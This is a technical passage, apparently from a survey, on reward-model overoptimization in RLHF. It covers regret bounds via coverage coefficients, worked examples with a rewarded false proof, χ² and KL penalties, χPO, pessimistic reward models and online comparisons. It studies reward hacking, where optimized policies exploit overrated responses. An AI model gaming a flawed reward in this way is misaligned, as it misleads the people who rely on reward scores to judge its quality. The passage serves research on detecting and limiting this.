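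The expected true rewards of π̂ and π_β differ by at most h/(2β) times the range of r*. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the difference between two distributions by the square root of their divergence. The bound is linear in h, so the quadratic rate does not apply to true reward. Either policy can have the higher expected true reward. In the earlier example with two responses, exaggerating the good response's reward raised expected true reward but also increased KL-regularized regret.

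Uniform closeness between two rewards is a strong requirement, and methods that assume it in theory often check something weaker in practice. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) predicts the policy that reinforcement learning would produce for a new reward by combining policies trained on other rewards. The paper bounds the predicted policy's divergence from the ideal policy when the new reward is uniformly close to a combination of the rewards implicit in the trained policies. But the score computed before using the method measures average fit, as the share of the new reward's variation that the combination explains on a sample of responses. The paper recommends drawing that sample from the responses on which the predicted policy will be judged, because a good average fit on one set of responses may not hold on another.

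### Average error

Nobody can check the largest error over 10⁴⁵⁰ strings, so most theorems use the average error ε² on responses from the reference policy. To see what this average guarantees, compare the learned policy π̂ with any other policy π. Their difference in expected true reward splits into three parts:

E_π[r*] − E_π̂[r*] = E_π[r* − r̂] + (E_π[r̂] − E_π̂[r̂]) + E_π̂[r̂ − r*].

The first part is how much the reward model underestimates the comparison policy π. The second is how far the learned policy π̂ falls short of π in learned reward. This shortfall is zero or negative if π̂ maximizes the learned reward, and at most β KL(π‖π_ref) if π̂ maximizes the learned reward minus a KL penalty. The third part is how much the reward model overestimates π̂.

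The first and third parts are average errors under π and π̂, while ε² is an average under π_ref. Reweighting converts one into the other:

E_π[|e|] = E_{π_ref}[(π/π_ref)|e|] ≤ √(E_{π_ref}[(π/π_ref)²]) × √(E_{π_ref}[e²]) = √(C(π)ε²).

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the last step uses the fact that the mean of (π/π_ref)² under π_ref is the mean of π/π_ref under π, which is the coverage coefficient C(π). Without a KL penalty, regret is therefore at most

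√(C(π)ε²) + √(C(π̂)ε²).

The first term depends on a comparison policy that the analyst chooses, so it is small whenever the reference policy gives good responses fairly often. The second depends on the policy the optimizer finds. The optimizer searches for high learned reward, which a response can have because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. If the overrated responses are rare under π_ref, moving toward them increases C(π̂), and the same ε² can then lead to a much larger loss of true reward.

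### Overoptimization in the example

In the four-response example, the reward model's only mistake is on D, the false proof, and its error ε² is 0.04 at every β. Only the learned policy changes:

| β | Probability of D | Learned reward | True reward | Overestimation | C(π̂) | √(C(π̂)ε²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 3.5% | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 1.2 | 0.22 |
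| 0.5 | 10.2% | 1.03 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 2.2 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 47.3% | 1.47 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 22.9 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 2.00 | 0.003 | 1.99 | 99.5 | 1.99 |

Learned reward rises all the way down the table. True reward rises at first, because the policy moves probability from C ("27") to the correct answers A and B faster than it moves probability to D. True reward peaks at 0.828 when β is about 0.55 and falls below the reference policy's 0.60 when β is about 0.27. Someone who saw only the learned reward would have no sign of this decline, except perhaps that average learned reward had passed 1, the highest true reward.

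The first part of the three-part split is zero at each β because the reward model scores A and B correctly, so the other two parts account for the whole loss. At β = 1, the policy loses 0.22 in true reward compared with always giving a correct answer. Of this, 0.15 is a shortfall in learned reward caused by the KL penalty, and 0.07 is overestimation. At β = 0.25, the policy beats the always-correct one by 0.47 in learned reward, but its learned reward exceeds its true reward by 0.95, so it loses 0.48 in true reward.

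The Cauchy–Schwarz bound is loose at the top of the table and almost exact at the bottom. It is tight when the policy departs from the reference mostly where the reward model is wrong. An optimizer that exploits a flaw in the reward model departs in this way, so the bound is most accurate when overoptimization is worst.

A KL penalty limits C(π̂) only indirectly. Jensen's inequality gives C(π̂) ≥ exp(KL(π̂‖π_ref)), so a policy at a divergence of 10 has a coverage coefficient of at least 22,000, and √(C(π̂)ε²) exceeds 1 unless ε is below 0.007. A small divergence does not guarantee a small C(π̂), because moving a little probability to an extremely rare response can make C(π̂) very large while barely changing the divergence. Penalties based on the χ² divergence limit C(π̂) directly, because that divergence equals C(π̂) − 1.

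### What no method can avoid

Some loss is unavoidable, however carefully a method uses the learned reward. Huang and colleagues consider any algorithm that can sample from π_ref and see each response's reference probability and learned reward, but not its true reward. They fix a prompt, a reference policy and a number C* that is at least 16 and no larger than the highest coverage coefficient of any policy. For every algorithm there is then a true reward, a learned reward with error ε² and a comparison policy with coverage coefficient at most C* such that

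regret ≥ ¼ √(C*ε²).

The result holds however many samples the algorithm draws. True and learned rewards lie between 0 and some R_max ≥ 1, so regret cannot exceed R_max, and the inequality can hold only if ε is at most 4R_max/√C*.

The example shows why such a bound exists. Suppose we see the learned rewards 1, 1, 0 and 2 but don't know whether the high score for D is right. Avoiding D loses 1 if its true reward is 2, and choosing D loses 1 if its true reward is 0. The reference probabilities and learned rewards are the same in both cases, so an algorithm must give D the same probability q in each. It loses at least 1 − q in the first case and at least q in the second, so its loss in the worse case is at least 0.5. Huang and colleagues' formula also gives 0.5 with C* = 100 and ε² = 0.04.

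A similar construction explains the square root. Suppose two separate groups of responses each have total reference probability 1/C, and the reward model scores every response zero. One group has a true reward of ε√C, and everything else has a true reward of zero. The mean squared error is (1/C) × ε²C = ε². A policy that samples from the good group in the reference proportions has coverage coefficient C and a true reward of ε√C. An algorithm has no information about which group is good, so in at least one of the two possible cases it picks the good group at most half the time and loses at least ½√(Cε²). This simplified argument is not Huang and colleagues' proof, which works for any reference policy.

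The lower bound describes the worst case, and its conditions exclude easy prompts. In the example, policies that give only correct answers have coverage coefficients of at most 10, so the condition C* ≥ 16 matters only for policies that rely heavily on D. Huang and colleagues also note that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of reward error, so bounds based on it may be conservative.

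Their lower bound has no term like C(π̂). In the worst case, no method can avoid the loss from poor coverage of good responses. But a pessimistic method, which discounts high scores on rare responses, can avoid the much larger loss from favoring overrated ones.

### How ties improve coverage

Regret is the difference in true reward between a policy that always gives a best response and the learned policy. When several responses tie for best, the comparison policy can use any mixture of them, because they all earn the same true reward. The bound therefore holds with the mixture with the smallest coverage coefficient.

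If S is the optimal set, any policy π that stays inside it satisfies

1 = (Σ_S π(y))² ≤ (Σ_S π(y)²/π_ref(y)) × (Σ_S π_ref(y)) = C(π) × π_ref(S),

again by Cauchy–Schwarz. So C(π) is at least 1/π_ref(S), with equality when π has the same proportions as the reference policy inside S. This is Dymetman's filtered model.

| Comparison policy | True reward | C(π) | √(C(π)ε²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B in the reference ratio | 1 | 1.67 | 0.26 |
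| Always A | 1 | 2 | 0.28 |
| A and B equally often | 1 | 3 | 0.35 |
| Always B | 1 | 10 | 0.63 |

A theorem that assumed a unique best response, with B taken as that response, would give a bound more than twice as large as necessary. The difference grows with the number of good responses. If a prompt has 1,000 equally good phrasings, each with a reference probability of 0.0005, any single phrasing has a coverage coefficient of 2,000, while the whole set has a coefficient of 2. The bound for a single phrasing is then about 32 times as large as the bound for the set. A long response almost always has a tiny probability by itself, so such results are of little use for language models unless they apply to equally good responses as a group.

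Near ties help almost as much. If B's true reward were 0.98, always giving A would be the only optimal policy, with C = 2. Mixing A and B in the reference ratio would lose just 0.003 in true reward and still have C = 1.67. More generally, we can compare the learned policy with a filtered policy on all responses within δ of the best, for any δ. Compared with the single best response, the first term of the bound then becomes at most

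δ + √(ε²/π_ref(S_δ)),

where S_δ is the set of those responses. Near ties make it expensive to identify the best response, but here they only enlarge the target. The overestimation term gets no such help, since it depends on the policy the optimizer finds.

### When low training error guarantees nothing

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* works out how low a reward model's average error must be to ensure that every policy that is optimal under the model has low regret. The analysis covers general reinforcement-learning problems, including those with many steps. Lukas (2025), one of its six authors, summarizes the paper for a wider audience.

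The paper measures reward error by the mean absolute difference between the reward model r̂ and the true reward on the training distribution, divided by the range of the true reward. It rescales regret so that the best achievable policy has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1. A training distribution is *safe* for an error level ϵ and a regret level L if every reward model with error at most ϵ leads only to policies with regret below L. A single reward model that breaks this condition makes the distribution unsafe, even if training is very unlikely to produce that model.

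The first results are positive. If the training distribution gives every response (or every action in every state) positive probability, it is safe for some ϵ > 0. Without regularization, it is enough that

ϵ < (1/√2) × (1 − γ) × (range of returns / range of rewards) × (lowest training probability) × L,

where the return is the discounted total reward of a policy and γ is the discount factor. This threshold is within a factor of √2 of the best possible. For regularized training, Lukas and his co-authors prove that a small enough error produces a policy with lower regret than the reference policy, provided that the reference policy minimizes the regularizer and is not already optimal for the regularized objective.

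Language models cannot realistically meet the first condition, because it requires the error to be below the lowest training probability multiplied by two factors whose product is at most 1. With 10⁴⁵⁰ strings, at least one must have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁵⁰ or less, so the error must be below 10⁻⁴⁵⁰.

In the four-response example, with a single step and γ = 0, the guaranteed threshold for L = 1 is about 0.007. The exact threshold is 0.01, which is √2 times as large. Raising D's learned reward from 0 to 1 ties it with A and B for first place, so always giving D becomes optimal under the reward model. This change affects one response in a hundred, so it adds an average error of 0.01. The actual reward model has an error of 0.02.

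The negative results generalize this example. Without regularization, a training distribution is unsafe if it gives less than ϵ total probability to everything that some policy with regret of at least L does. If there are at least 1/ϵ policies with that much regret, and no two of them ever take the same action in the same state, then every training distribution is unsafe, because its probabilities sum to one and cannot cover all of these policies well. At ϵ = 0.01, a hundred such policies are enough. Lukas gives the example of harmful answers written in unusual styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space, where each style can be rare in training even if harmful answers as a whole are common.

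Regularization does not rule out these failures. The paper shows that, for any fixed regularization strength, a data distribution is unsafe if it gives low enough probability to the actions of some deterministic policy with the worst possible regret. The threshold depends on the problem and the regularizer. A separate theorem covers RLHF with Bradley–Terry preferences and a KL penalty. If the reference policy gives every response positive probability, and each prompt has at least one response that has low true reward and is sufficiently unlikely under that policy, then data from the reference policy are unsafe for RLHF, whatever the mix of prompts.

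The KL penalty fails here partly because RLHF learns from choices, and predicted choice probabilities can be nearly right even when a learned reward is far too high. So few comparisons in the example involve D that the average error in predicted choice probabilities never exceeds 0.013, however high D's learned reward is. But with a learned reward of 10 for D, the KL-regularized policy gives D 99 percent of the time even at β = 1. The mean squared reward error ε² would rise to 1 and reveal the problem, but nobody observes the true rewards needed to calculate it directly.

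For training without regularization, the paper also shows that a distribution is safe if and only if it satisfies a certain set of linear inequalities. The coefficients depend on the true reward, so this test works only in toy problems where the true reward is known.

These theorems show that bad reward models exist within a given error level, but not how likely a neural network is to learn one. Lukas acknowledges that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis predicts, and that nobody yet knows how many of RLHF's observed failures come from this mechanism. He calls the results weak evidence that current alignment methods are not mature enough for high-stakes use, which seems fair.

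### Why maximum likelihood can fail

Even without an adversary, ordinary maximum-likelihood training can produce a bad reward model with a probability that doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, if the dataset always contains some responses that appear about once.

Suppose a dataset has n comparisons and D's reference probability is 1/(2n) instead of 0.01. D then appears in exactly one comparison about 37 percent of the time. As before, it wins that comparison 36 percent of the time, and a fit that caps rewards at 2 then gives D a reward of 2. The example's reward model therefore arises in about 13 percent of datasets at every large n, so always choosing the top-ranked response has an expected regret of at least 0.13 however much data we collect. More data eventually corrects the reward of any fixed response, but a language model can produce so many responses that there are always others with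 a probability near 1/n.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) studied how accurately maximum likelihood learns rewards that are linear in d features, and *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares its results with theirs. The 2023 bound on the error in the reward's parameters shrinks like √(d/n), apart from a small regularization term. However, it weights each direction of error by how much the compared responses vary in that direction. If very few comparisons involve D, an error that affects only D's reward gets almost no weight, so the fitted reward can be accurate by this measure and still rank D first. To address this, Zhu and colleagues chose policies by a pessimistic estimate of each policy's reward.

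For nonlinear rewards, their bound also includes a constant that remains even with infinite data. Chen, Chen and colleagues remove that constant and replace the unknown true parameters in the bound with the learned ones. They present the result as a bound that people can compute and use to decide which comparisons to collect next.

Their conditions make this difficult for large reward models. The theorem requires a positive value of α, the smallest eigenvalue of a d × d matrix built from one gradient vector per comparison. A matrix built from n vectors has rank at most n, so α is zero whenever the reward model has more parameters (d) than comparisons (n), as when a model with billions of parameters is trained on a million comparisons. The theorem also requires bounds on the reward's value, gradient and second derivatives over every possible response, and nobody can check every response. The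 result is more practical for a reward model that trains only a small final layer on fixed features.

### The generalization bounds of 2026

Recent theorems about how well a policy will do on new prompts differ in how they treat an inaccurate reward. Developers may want to check whether they can calculate a theorem's constants from data they have before relying on it.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between the training objective measured on a sample and its value under the true reward. They test a policy on n prompts with K responses per prompt, using a learned reward between 0 and 1 and clipping each log-ratio log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] to lie between −τ and τ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most the sum of three errors:

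- sampling error, (1 + 2βτ)[√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK))];
- reward shift error, √(C(π)ε²);
- clipping error, β times the average amount that clipping removes from a log-ratio.

A developer can calculate the sampling error exactly. With 10,000 prompts, four responses each, β = 0.1, τ = 10 and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.07. The clipping error is easy to estimate because both models' probabilities are available for every sampled response.

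The reward shift error is the same Cauchy–Schwarz term, extended to cover differences between the prompts used for training the reward model and those used for testing. Tang and colleagues note that ε² typically cannot be observed from pairwise preferences. Developers can estimate the coverage coefficient from sampled probability ratios if the prompts come from the same distribution, but a few rare responses with very large ratios can dominate the average. Developers therefore cannot calculate the reward shift error, which is the only term that involves reward-model error, and testing on more prompts does not reduce it.

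Their analysis suggests that collecting comparisons closer to the current policy would make it smaller. If half of the responses used to train the reward model came from π̂, the training distribution would give every response at least half the probability that π̂ does. The coverage coefficient relative to that distribution would then be at most 2 for any π̂. In the example, D would appear often enough at β = 0.25 for annotators to expose the false proof. But training against the corrected reward would produce a new policy, so the guarantee would require new comparisons after each substantial change.

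Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) define coverage differently in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. They assume that every response has a known feature vector, that the true reward is linear in those features, and that training on n prompts uses the true reward itself. Their *feature coverage* condition requires the variation in features on the training prompts to account for any response's feature vector up to a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. KL-regularized regret on new prompts then shrinks like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, and this rate does not depend on the number of features.

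The result is about learning from a limited set of prompts. It gives no protection against an inaccurate reward model, because its setting doesn't include one. Its main constant can't be calculated from a single dataset, since it is the largest value of an expression over all pairs of datasets that differ in one prompt. That expression divides by the smallest positive eigenvalues of feature covariance matrices, which can be very close to zero. Simulations with 24 and 32 features agreed with the predicted rate. For stochastic gradient ascent, the theorem requires about n⁴ training steps to reach that rate with n prompts, or a trillion for 1,000 prompts.

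Cho and Sun do allow for an inaccurate learned reward. Their method trains the reward model under differential privacy, which adds enough noise that no single record can noticeably affect the result. If ε_p is the privacy budget, with smaller values meaning stronger protection, KL-regularized regret is at most of order

d/(βn) + d/(βn²ε_p²),

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is what the quadratic bound would suggest, since a linear reward with d features has a squared error of order d/n, and dividing by β turns that into regret. The second term is the cost of privacy, and it becomes the smaller of the two once n exceeds 1/ε_p². For a fixed β, Cho and Sun also prove that no private method can beat a rate of d/n in the worst case, so when data are plentiful their method has the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

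This rate requires strong conditions. The true reward must be linear in known features, comparisons must vary in every feature direction, and no candidate policy may give any response more than a fixed multiple of its reference probability. KL-regularized policies with rewards between −1 and 1 satisfy the last condition, but the multiple can be as large as exp(2/β), which is about 485 million at β = 0.1.

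Developers know d, n, β and ε_p, and can estimate from sampled pairs how much the features vary. They still can't calculate a numerical bound, because the stated rate leaves out its constants. One of these constants involves the curvature of the Bradley–Terry loss, which falls rapidly as the permitted range of rewards grows. For rewards between −5 and 5, the theorem's lower limit on that curvature includes a factor of 0.000045.

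## Regularizers and pessimistic methods that limit the loss

A reward model can badly overrate responses that the reference policy rarely gives, and the possible loss grows with the learned policy's coverage coefficient, C(π̂). A method can limit this loss by keeping the learned policy from putting much probability on rare responses, by lowering their scores, or by collecting labels for them. The standard KL penalty discourages the policy from moving probability to rare responses, but only very weakly.

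### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

Suppose a policy gives 1 percent of its probability to one rare response and divides the other 99 percent as the reference policy does:

| Reference probability of the rare response | KL divergence | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.014 | 1.08 |
| One in a million | 0.08 | 101 |
| One in a trillion | 0.22 | 100 million |

Between the last two rows, the response becomes a million times rarer. The coverage coefficient also grows by a factor of about a million, but the KL divergence rises by only 0.14.

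The same thing happens in the four-response example if D, the false proof, has a reference probability of one in a million instead of one in a hundred. The reward-model error ε² falls from 0.04 to 0.000004, but the KL-regularized optimum still gives D half of the probability at β ≈ 0.075 and 99.9 percent at β = 0.05.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that KL regularization can fail when the reward error e is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the average of exp(se) is infinite for every s > 0. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, but their true reward is no higher than the reference policy's.

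When the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, a policy can gain a huge learned reward while staying very close to the reference policy in KL divergence. Let P be the probability, under the reference policy, that the error exceeds t. Suppose a policy follows the reference most of the time, but with probability p draws only from responses whose error exceeds t. This adds at least about pt to the learned reward, and the KL divergence is at most p log(1/P). For a heavy-tailed error, log(1/P) can be tiny compared with t, so some p makes pt huge and p log(1/P) negligible.

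For example, suppose P = 1/t³, so ε² = 3. With t = 1,000,000 and p = 0.0002, the learned reward rises by about 300 while the divergence is at most 0.0083. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected true reward changes by at most 0.0002. The policy's coverage coefficient is about 40 billion.

Real reward models, however, have bounded outputs. With a length limit there are only finitely many responses, so the error cannot be heavy-tailed in this sense. Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result for light-tailed errors, and the reward models they tested were consistent with light tails. If all errors lie in an interval of length L, the average error under π exceeds the average under π_ref by at most L√(KL/2), so a small enough KL divergence limits overestimation.

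However, this bound depends on the range of the errors, not on ε². Making D ten thousand times rarer divides ε² by ten thousand but leaves L at 2, so the bound doesn't improve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes a related point about distance in general. A small change can concentrate probability on an exploit that is already near the baseline, so we can't rank methods by vulnerability using distance alone.

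### Penalizing the coverage coefficient

The χ² divergence, in the convention used here, is

½ E_{π_ref}[(π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)²] = ½(C(π) − 1).

A χ² penalty with weight β therefore charges directly for the quantity that makes overestimation expensive. The policy that maximizes E_π[r̂(y)] − (β/2)(C(π) − 1) is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, (r̂(y) − c)/β),

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. A response's share now rises linearly with its learned reward, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially.

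The guarantee follows from the three-part split of regret. Because π̂ maximizes the penalized learned reward, its learned reward falls short of any comparison policy π by at most (β/2)(C(π) − C(π̂)). Adding the two Cauchy–Schwarz terms gives

regret ≤ √(C(π)ε²) + (β/2)C(π) + [√(C(π̂)ε²) − (β/2)C(π̂)].

The bracketed term is at most ε²/(2β) for any C(π̂), because the penalty grows faster than the overestimation it has to offset. Setting β = ε/√C(π) makes the whole bound 2√(C(π)ε²). This is within a factor of eight of the lower bound that Huang, Block and colleagues proved for every method that uses only the learned reward.

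Here is the true reward in the four-response example when training uses the faulty learned reward. The last column adds a KL penalty of weight β to the χ² penalty:

| β | KL | χ² | χ² and KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | under 0.001 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | under 0.001 | 0 | 0.07 |

The highest true reward at any β is about 0.83 with KL, 0.97 with χ² and 0.93 with both. The same β means a different strength under each penalty, so the rows are not directly comparable, and it is fairer to compare policies with the same learned reward. KL at β = 0.5 and χ² at β = 0.62 both reach a learned reward of about 1.03, but the KL policy gives D 10.2 percent of the time and the χ² policy 3.2 percent. The KL policy is still closer to the reference by KL divergence, at 0.38 compared with 0.50.

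χ² only postpones the failure. Its true reward falls below the reference policy's 0.60 at β ≈ 0.026, and at β = 0.01 the policy always gives D. The advantage is that this point moves with D's rarity. If D's reference probability were one in a million, D would reach half of the probability at β ≈ 0.000002 under χ², compared with 0.075 under KL.

A drawback of the χ² penalty is that it restricts rare good responses as much as rare overrated ones. Suppose a prompt's only correct answer has a reference probability of one in a million, and the reward model correctly scores it 1 and everything else 0. At β = 0.1, the answer's probability can rise to about 2 percent under the KL penalty, but only to 11 in a million under the χ² penalty. Responses with tied scores keep the ratio of their reference probabilities under both penalties. The bound 2√(C(π)ε²) is much weaker for a policy that always gives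 B (1.26, which is vacuous) than for one that mixes A and B in the reference ratio (0.52).

### A χ² version of DPO

A sampling method can apply a χ² penalty at inference. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the penalty into training with χPO, which changes one function in the DPO loss. DPO works because the KL-regularized optimum satisfies r(y) = β log z plus a constant, where z = π(y)/π_ref(y), and the constant cancels when the loss compares two responses.

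A pure χ² penalty does not allow the same substitution. Its optimum can give a response a probability of exactly zero, as it does for C in the example when β is 0.62 or less, and the reward of such a response can't be recovered from its probability. Huang, Zhan and colleagues therefore add the two penalties together. The combined divergence averages ½(z − 1)² + z log z, whose derivative is φ(z) = z + log z, and its optimum satisfies r(y) = βφ(z) plus a constant. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives the χPO loss,

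−log σ( clip[ βφ(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − βφ(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ] ),

where clip limits the difference to the range from −2R to 2R, and R is the highest possible true reward.

When the ratio z is well below 1, log z dominates and χPO behaves like DPO. When z is large, the linear term z dominates, so the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of order 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under KL. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, those factors are about 11 and 22,000.

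The same property makes the split between tied responses less sensitive to noise. With learned rewards of 1.1 for A and 0.9 for B, the KL-regularized optimum at β = 0.1 produced A 37 times as often as B. Under the combined penalty the ratio is about 12 to 1, so B's probability is 7.5 percent instead of less than 3 percent.

The guarantee for χPO assumes that annotators follow Bradley–Terry, that they compare pairs drawn from π_ref, that the policy class Π contains the optimum under the combined penalty, and that the difference between any two implicit rewards is at most V. With n comparisons, and with probability at least 1 − δ, regret against every comparison policy π is at most a constant times

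√(C(π)s²) + βC(π) + s²/β, where s² = V² exp(4R) log(|Π|/δ)/n.

Like the χ² bound above, this bound depends on the coverage of the comparison policy alone, whereas DPO's guarantees depend on the worst coverage of any policy in the class. The factor exp(2R) in s is 7.4 for rewards up to 1 and 22,000 for rewards up to 5, so the regret bound is small only with very large datasets. The best β depends on C(π), which developers don't know. If they choose β without it, the bound grows linearly with C(π) instead of with its square root.

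Huang, Zhan and colleagues illustrate the difference with another four-response problem. A safe response has a reference probability of 1/2 and a reward of 1/2. Two rare responses have a probability of 1/(2n) each, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The last response is common and has a reward of 0. With n comparisons, there is a constant chance that neither rare response appears in the data, so the fitted reward may swap their rewards. DPO with β = 1/(2 log n) then gives the bad rare response half of the probability. It also lowers the probability of every response in the dataset, including the preferred ones. χPO with β proportional to 1/√n gives the bad rare response a probability of order 1/√n.

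With a slightly larger β, DPO would match χPO's rate in this problem. At β = 1/log n, a direct calculation gives a regret of about 1/√n against the safe response. Huang, Zhan and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to rule out every β.

They tested χPO by training Pythia-1B to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. These are win rates against a baseline, with standard errors over three seeds:

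| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

χPO and DPO show no clear difference with the standard settings in the first row. The large gaps occur with weak regularization or long training, and they arise partly because χPO applies a stronger penalty at the same β. The experiment is good evidence that χPO tolerates badly chosen settings, but it doesn't show that χPO beats a well-tuned DPO.

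### Pessimism and the supervised term

A pessimistic method evaluates each policy by the least favourable reward function that still fits the data reasonably well. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, express this as a game. A policy tries to maximize its reward, while an adversary picks the reward function. The adversary has to balance two aims, which are fitting the comparisons and making the policy look bad. With L(r) for the average ranking loss, q for a baseline distribution over responses and α for the weight of the second aim, the problem is

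max over π, min over r: L(r) + α( E_π[r] − E_q[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) ).

The baseline is necessary because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Solving such a game directly would mean training two large models against each other. Three steps turn it into an ordinary loss:

1. Swap the maximum and the minimum, which Liu and colleagues justify under regularity conditions.
2. For a fixed r, the best policy is the KL-regularized optimum π_r, and the maximum of E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) is β log Z.
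3. Replace r with β log[π_r/π_ref] + β log Z, as in DPO. The β log Z terms cancel.

The remaining objective is, up to a constant, the DPO loss minus αβE_q[log π(y)]. The second term is the usual loss for supervised training on responses drawn from q, such as the winners in the dataset. Many developers already added this term to DPO because it seemed to help. Under this derivation, the term can be interpreted as pessimism about the reward.

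Liu and colleagues give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. In the only comparison, the first beats the second. DPO can minimize its loss and still give the third response a high probability. The supervised term prevents this by raising the first response's probability to 1.

For general reward classes, their guarantee bounds regret by a term of order C²√(N/n), where n is the number of comparisons, N measures the complexity of the reward class and C is a coverage coefficient for the comparison policy alone. This guarantee applies to the game, but Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that it can fail for the simplified loss if the policy class is not convex, meaning that a mixture of two policies in the class may lie outside it. The class of language models with a fixed architecture is not convex.

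The example with two rare responses shows how the supervised term can fail. The learner has to choose between two policies, one for each possible reward function. The reference policy gives both rare responses the same probability, so the average of log π(y) under the reference is the same for both policies. The supervised term therefore doesn't distinguish between them, and the learner makes the same choice as it would with DPO alone.

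The term can also limit how much a policy improves. If annotators compared pairs from the reference policy in the prime-number example, the winners would be 59 percent A, 12 percent B, 28 percent C and 1 percent D. C wins that often because it is sometimes paired with itself and sometimes beats a correct answer by chance. A policy that only imitated the winners would give a wrong answer 29 percent of the time and would still produce A five times as often as B.

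Liu and colleagues report that the combined objective, RPO, consistently outperforms DPO on two 7-billion-parameter chat models from the Zephyr series. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) later found that DPO did better than RPO on a 1-billion-parameter model trained to summarize posts. Summaries from the RPO model beat human-written ones 34.0 percent of the time, compared with 38.8 percent for DPO and 39.2 percent for χPO.

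### Pessimistic reward models

Xu and colleagues keep the game but drop the KL penalty, which they consider too pessimistic about good policies that differ greatly from the reference. Their method, PET, takes an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to minimize

E_{π_r}[r] − E_{π_ref}[r] + λL(r),

where π_r is the policy that draws n responses and returns the one r scores highest. No other best-of-n policy with the same n and the same base model has a higher average score under r, so the policy's side of the game is already solved. Each training step samples responses, finds the current favourite, and lowers its score relative to typical responses while the term λL(r) keeps the reward model consistent with the comparisons. Developers can then train a policy on the result without a penalty.

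In the example, D has the highest learned reward. For large n, lowering that reward from 2 to 1 reduces the first two terms by 0.99. If D appears in only one of 50 comparisons, where it beat C, the change raises the average ranking loss by 0.004. The pessimistic reward therefore removes D's advantage over A and B unless λ is above about 270.

But a rare good response is treated nearly the same way. If B alone had the top score, lowering that score by a small amount would reduce the first two terms by 90 percent of that amount, and B also appears in few comparisons. A response keeps a high pessimistic score only if enough comparisons support it.

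The theorem assumes that the true reward is in the model class, that rewards lie between −R and R, and that training finds the exact solution. The best-of-n policy under the pessimistic reward then competes with every best-of-n policy that the data cover, up to an error that shrinks like 1/√n_c for n_c comparisons. It does not cover a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the same reward, which is the version that Xu and colleagues recommend. They tested that version only empirically:

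| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The win rates are measured against human summaries, with Qwen-2.5-32B as the judge. Without a penalty, the policy collapses under the ordinary reward model but not under the pessimistic one. The policy with a divergence of 114 from the reference performs well, which is direct evidence that this distance is a poor measure of overoptimization. However, its win rate is only 0.6 points higher than that of ordinary training with a KL penalty. PET did better at writing positive film reviews, scoring 98.3 percent to DPO's 95.0.

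### Robustness to reweighted data

Distributionally robust methods minimize the largest average loss over all datasets close to the observed one, for example within a fixed KL or χ² divergence. This protects against a change in the mix of prompts or annotators, because some of those datasets give more weight to groups that are rare in training.

Robustness to reweighting helps much less against overrated responses. An adversary that only reweights existing comparisons provides no information about D if D never appears in them. If D appears once and wins, robustness can make the overrating worse. Under the true rewards, a comparison in which D beats A has a loss of 1.31, compared with 0.31 if A beats D. The adversary puts extra weight on comparisons with high losses, which gives the learner more reason to raise D's reward, whereas pessimism about rewards would lower it.

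### Collecting comparisons during training

These methods all use a fixed dataset, so they can only avoid or penalize rare responses. Sampling from the current policy makes it possible to learn which rare responses are good. Two versions of this idea differ greatly in the resources they require.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song et al., 2024) compares DPO with RLHF that computes its KL penalty on fresh samples from the policy, which requires no new labels. DPO needs data that cover every policy in its class, while RLHF needs coverage only for policies within some KL divergence of the reference. If learned rewards span a range R and the KL penalty has weight β, any policy that scores at least as well as the reference on the penalized objective has a KL divergence of at most R/β from the reference.

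That region can still be too large. In the example, R/β is 20 at β = 0.1, so the region includes the policy that always gives D, whose divergence is only 4.6. Fresh samples make the KL penalty effective, but they do not correct errors in the reward.

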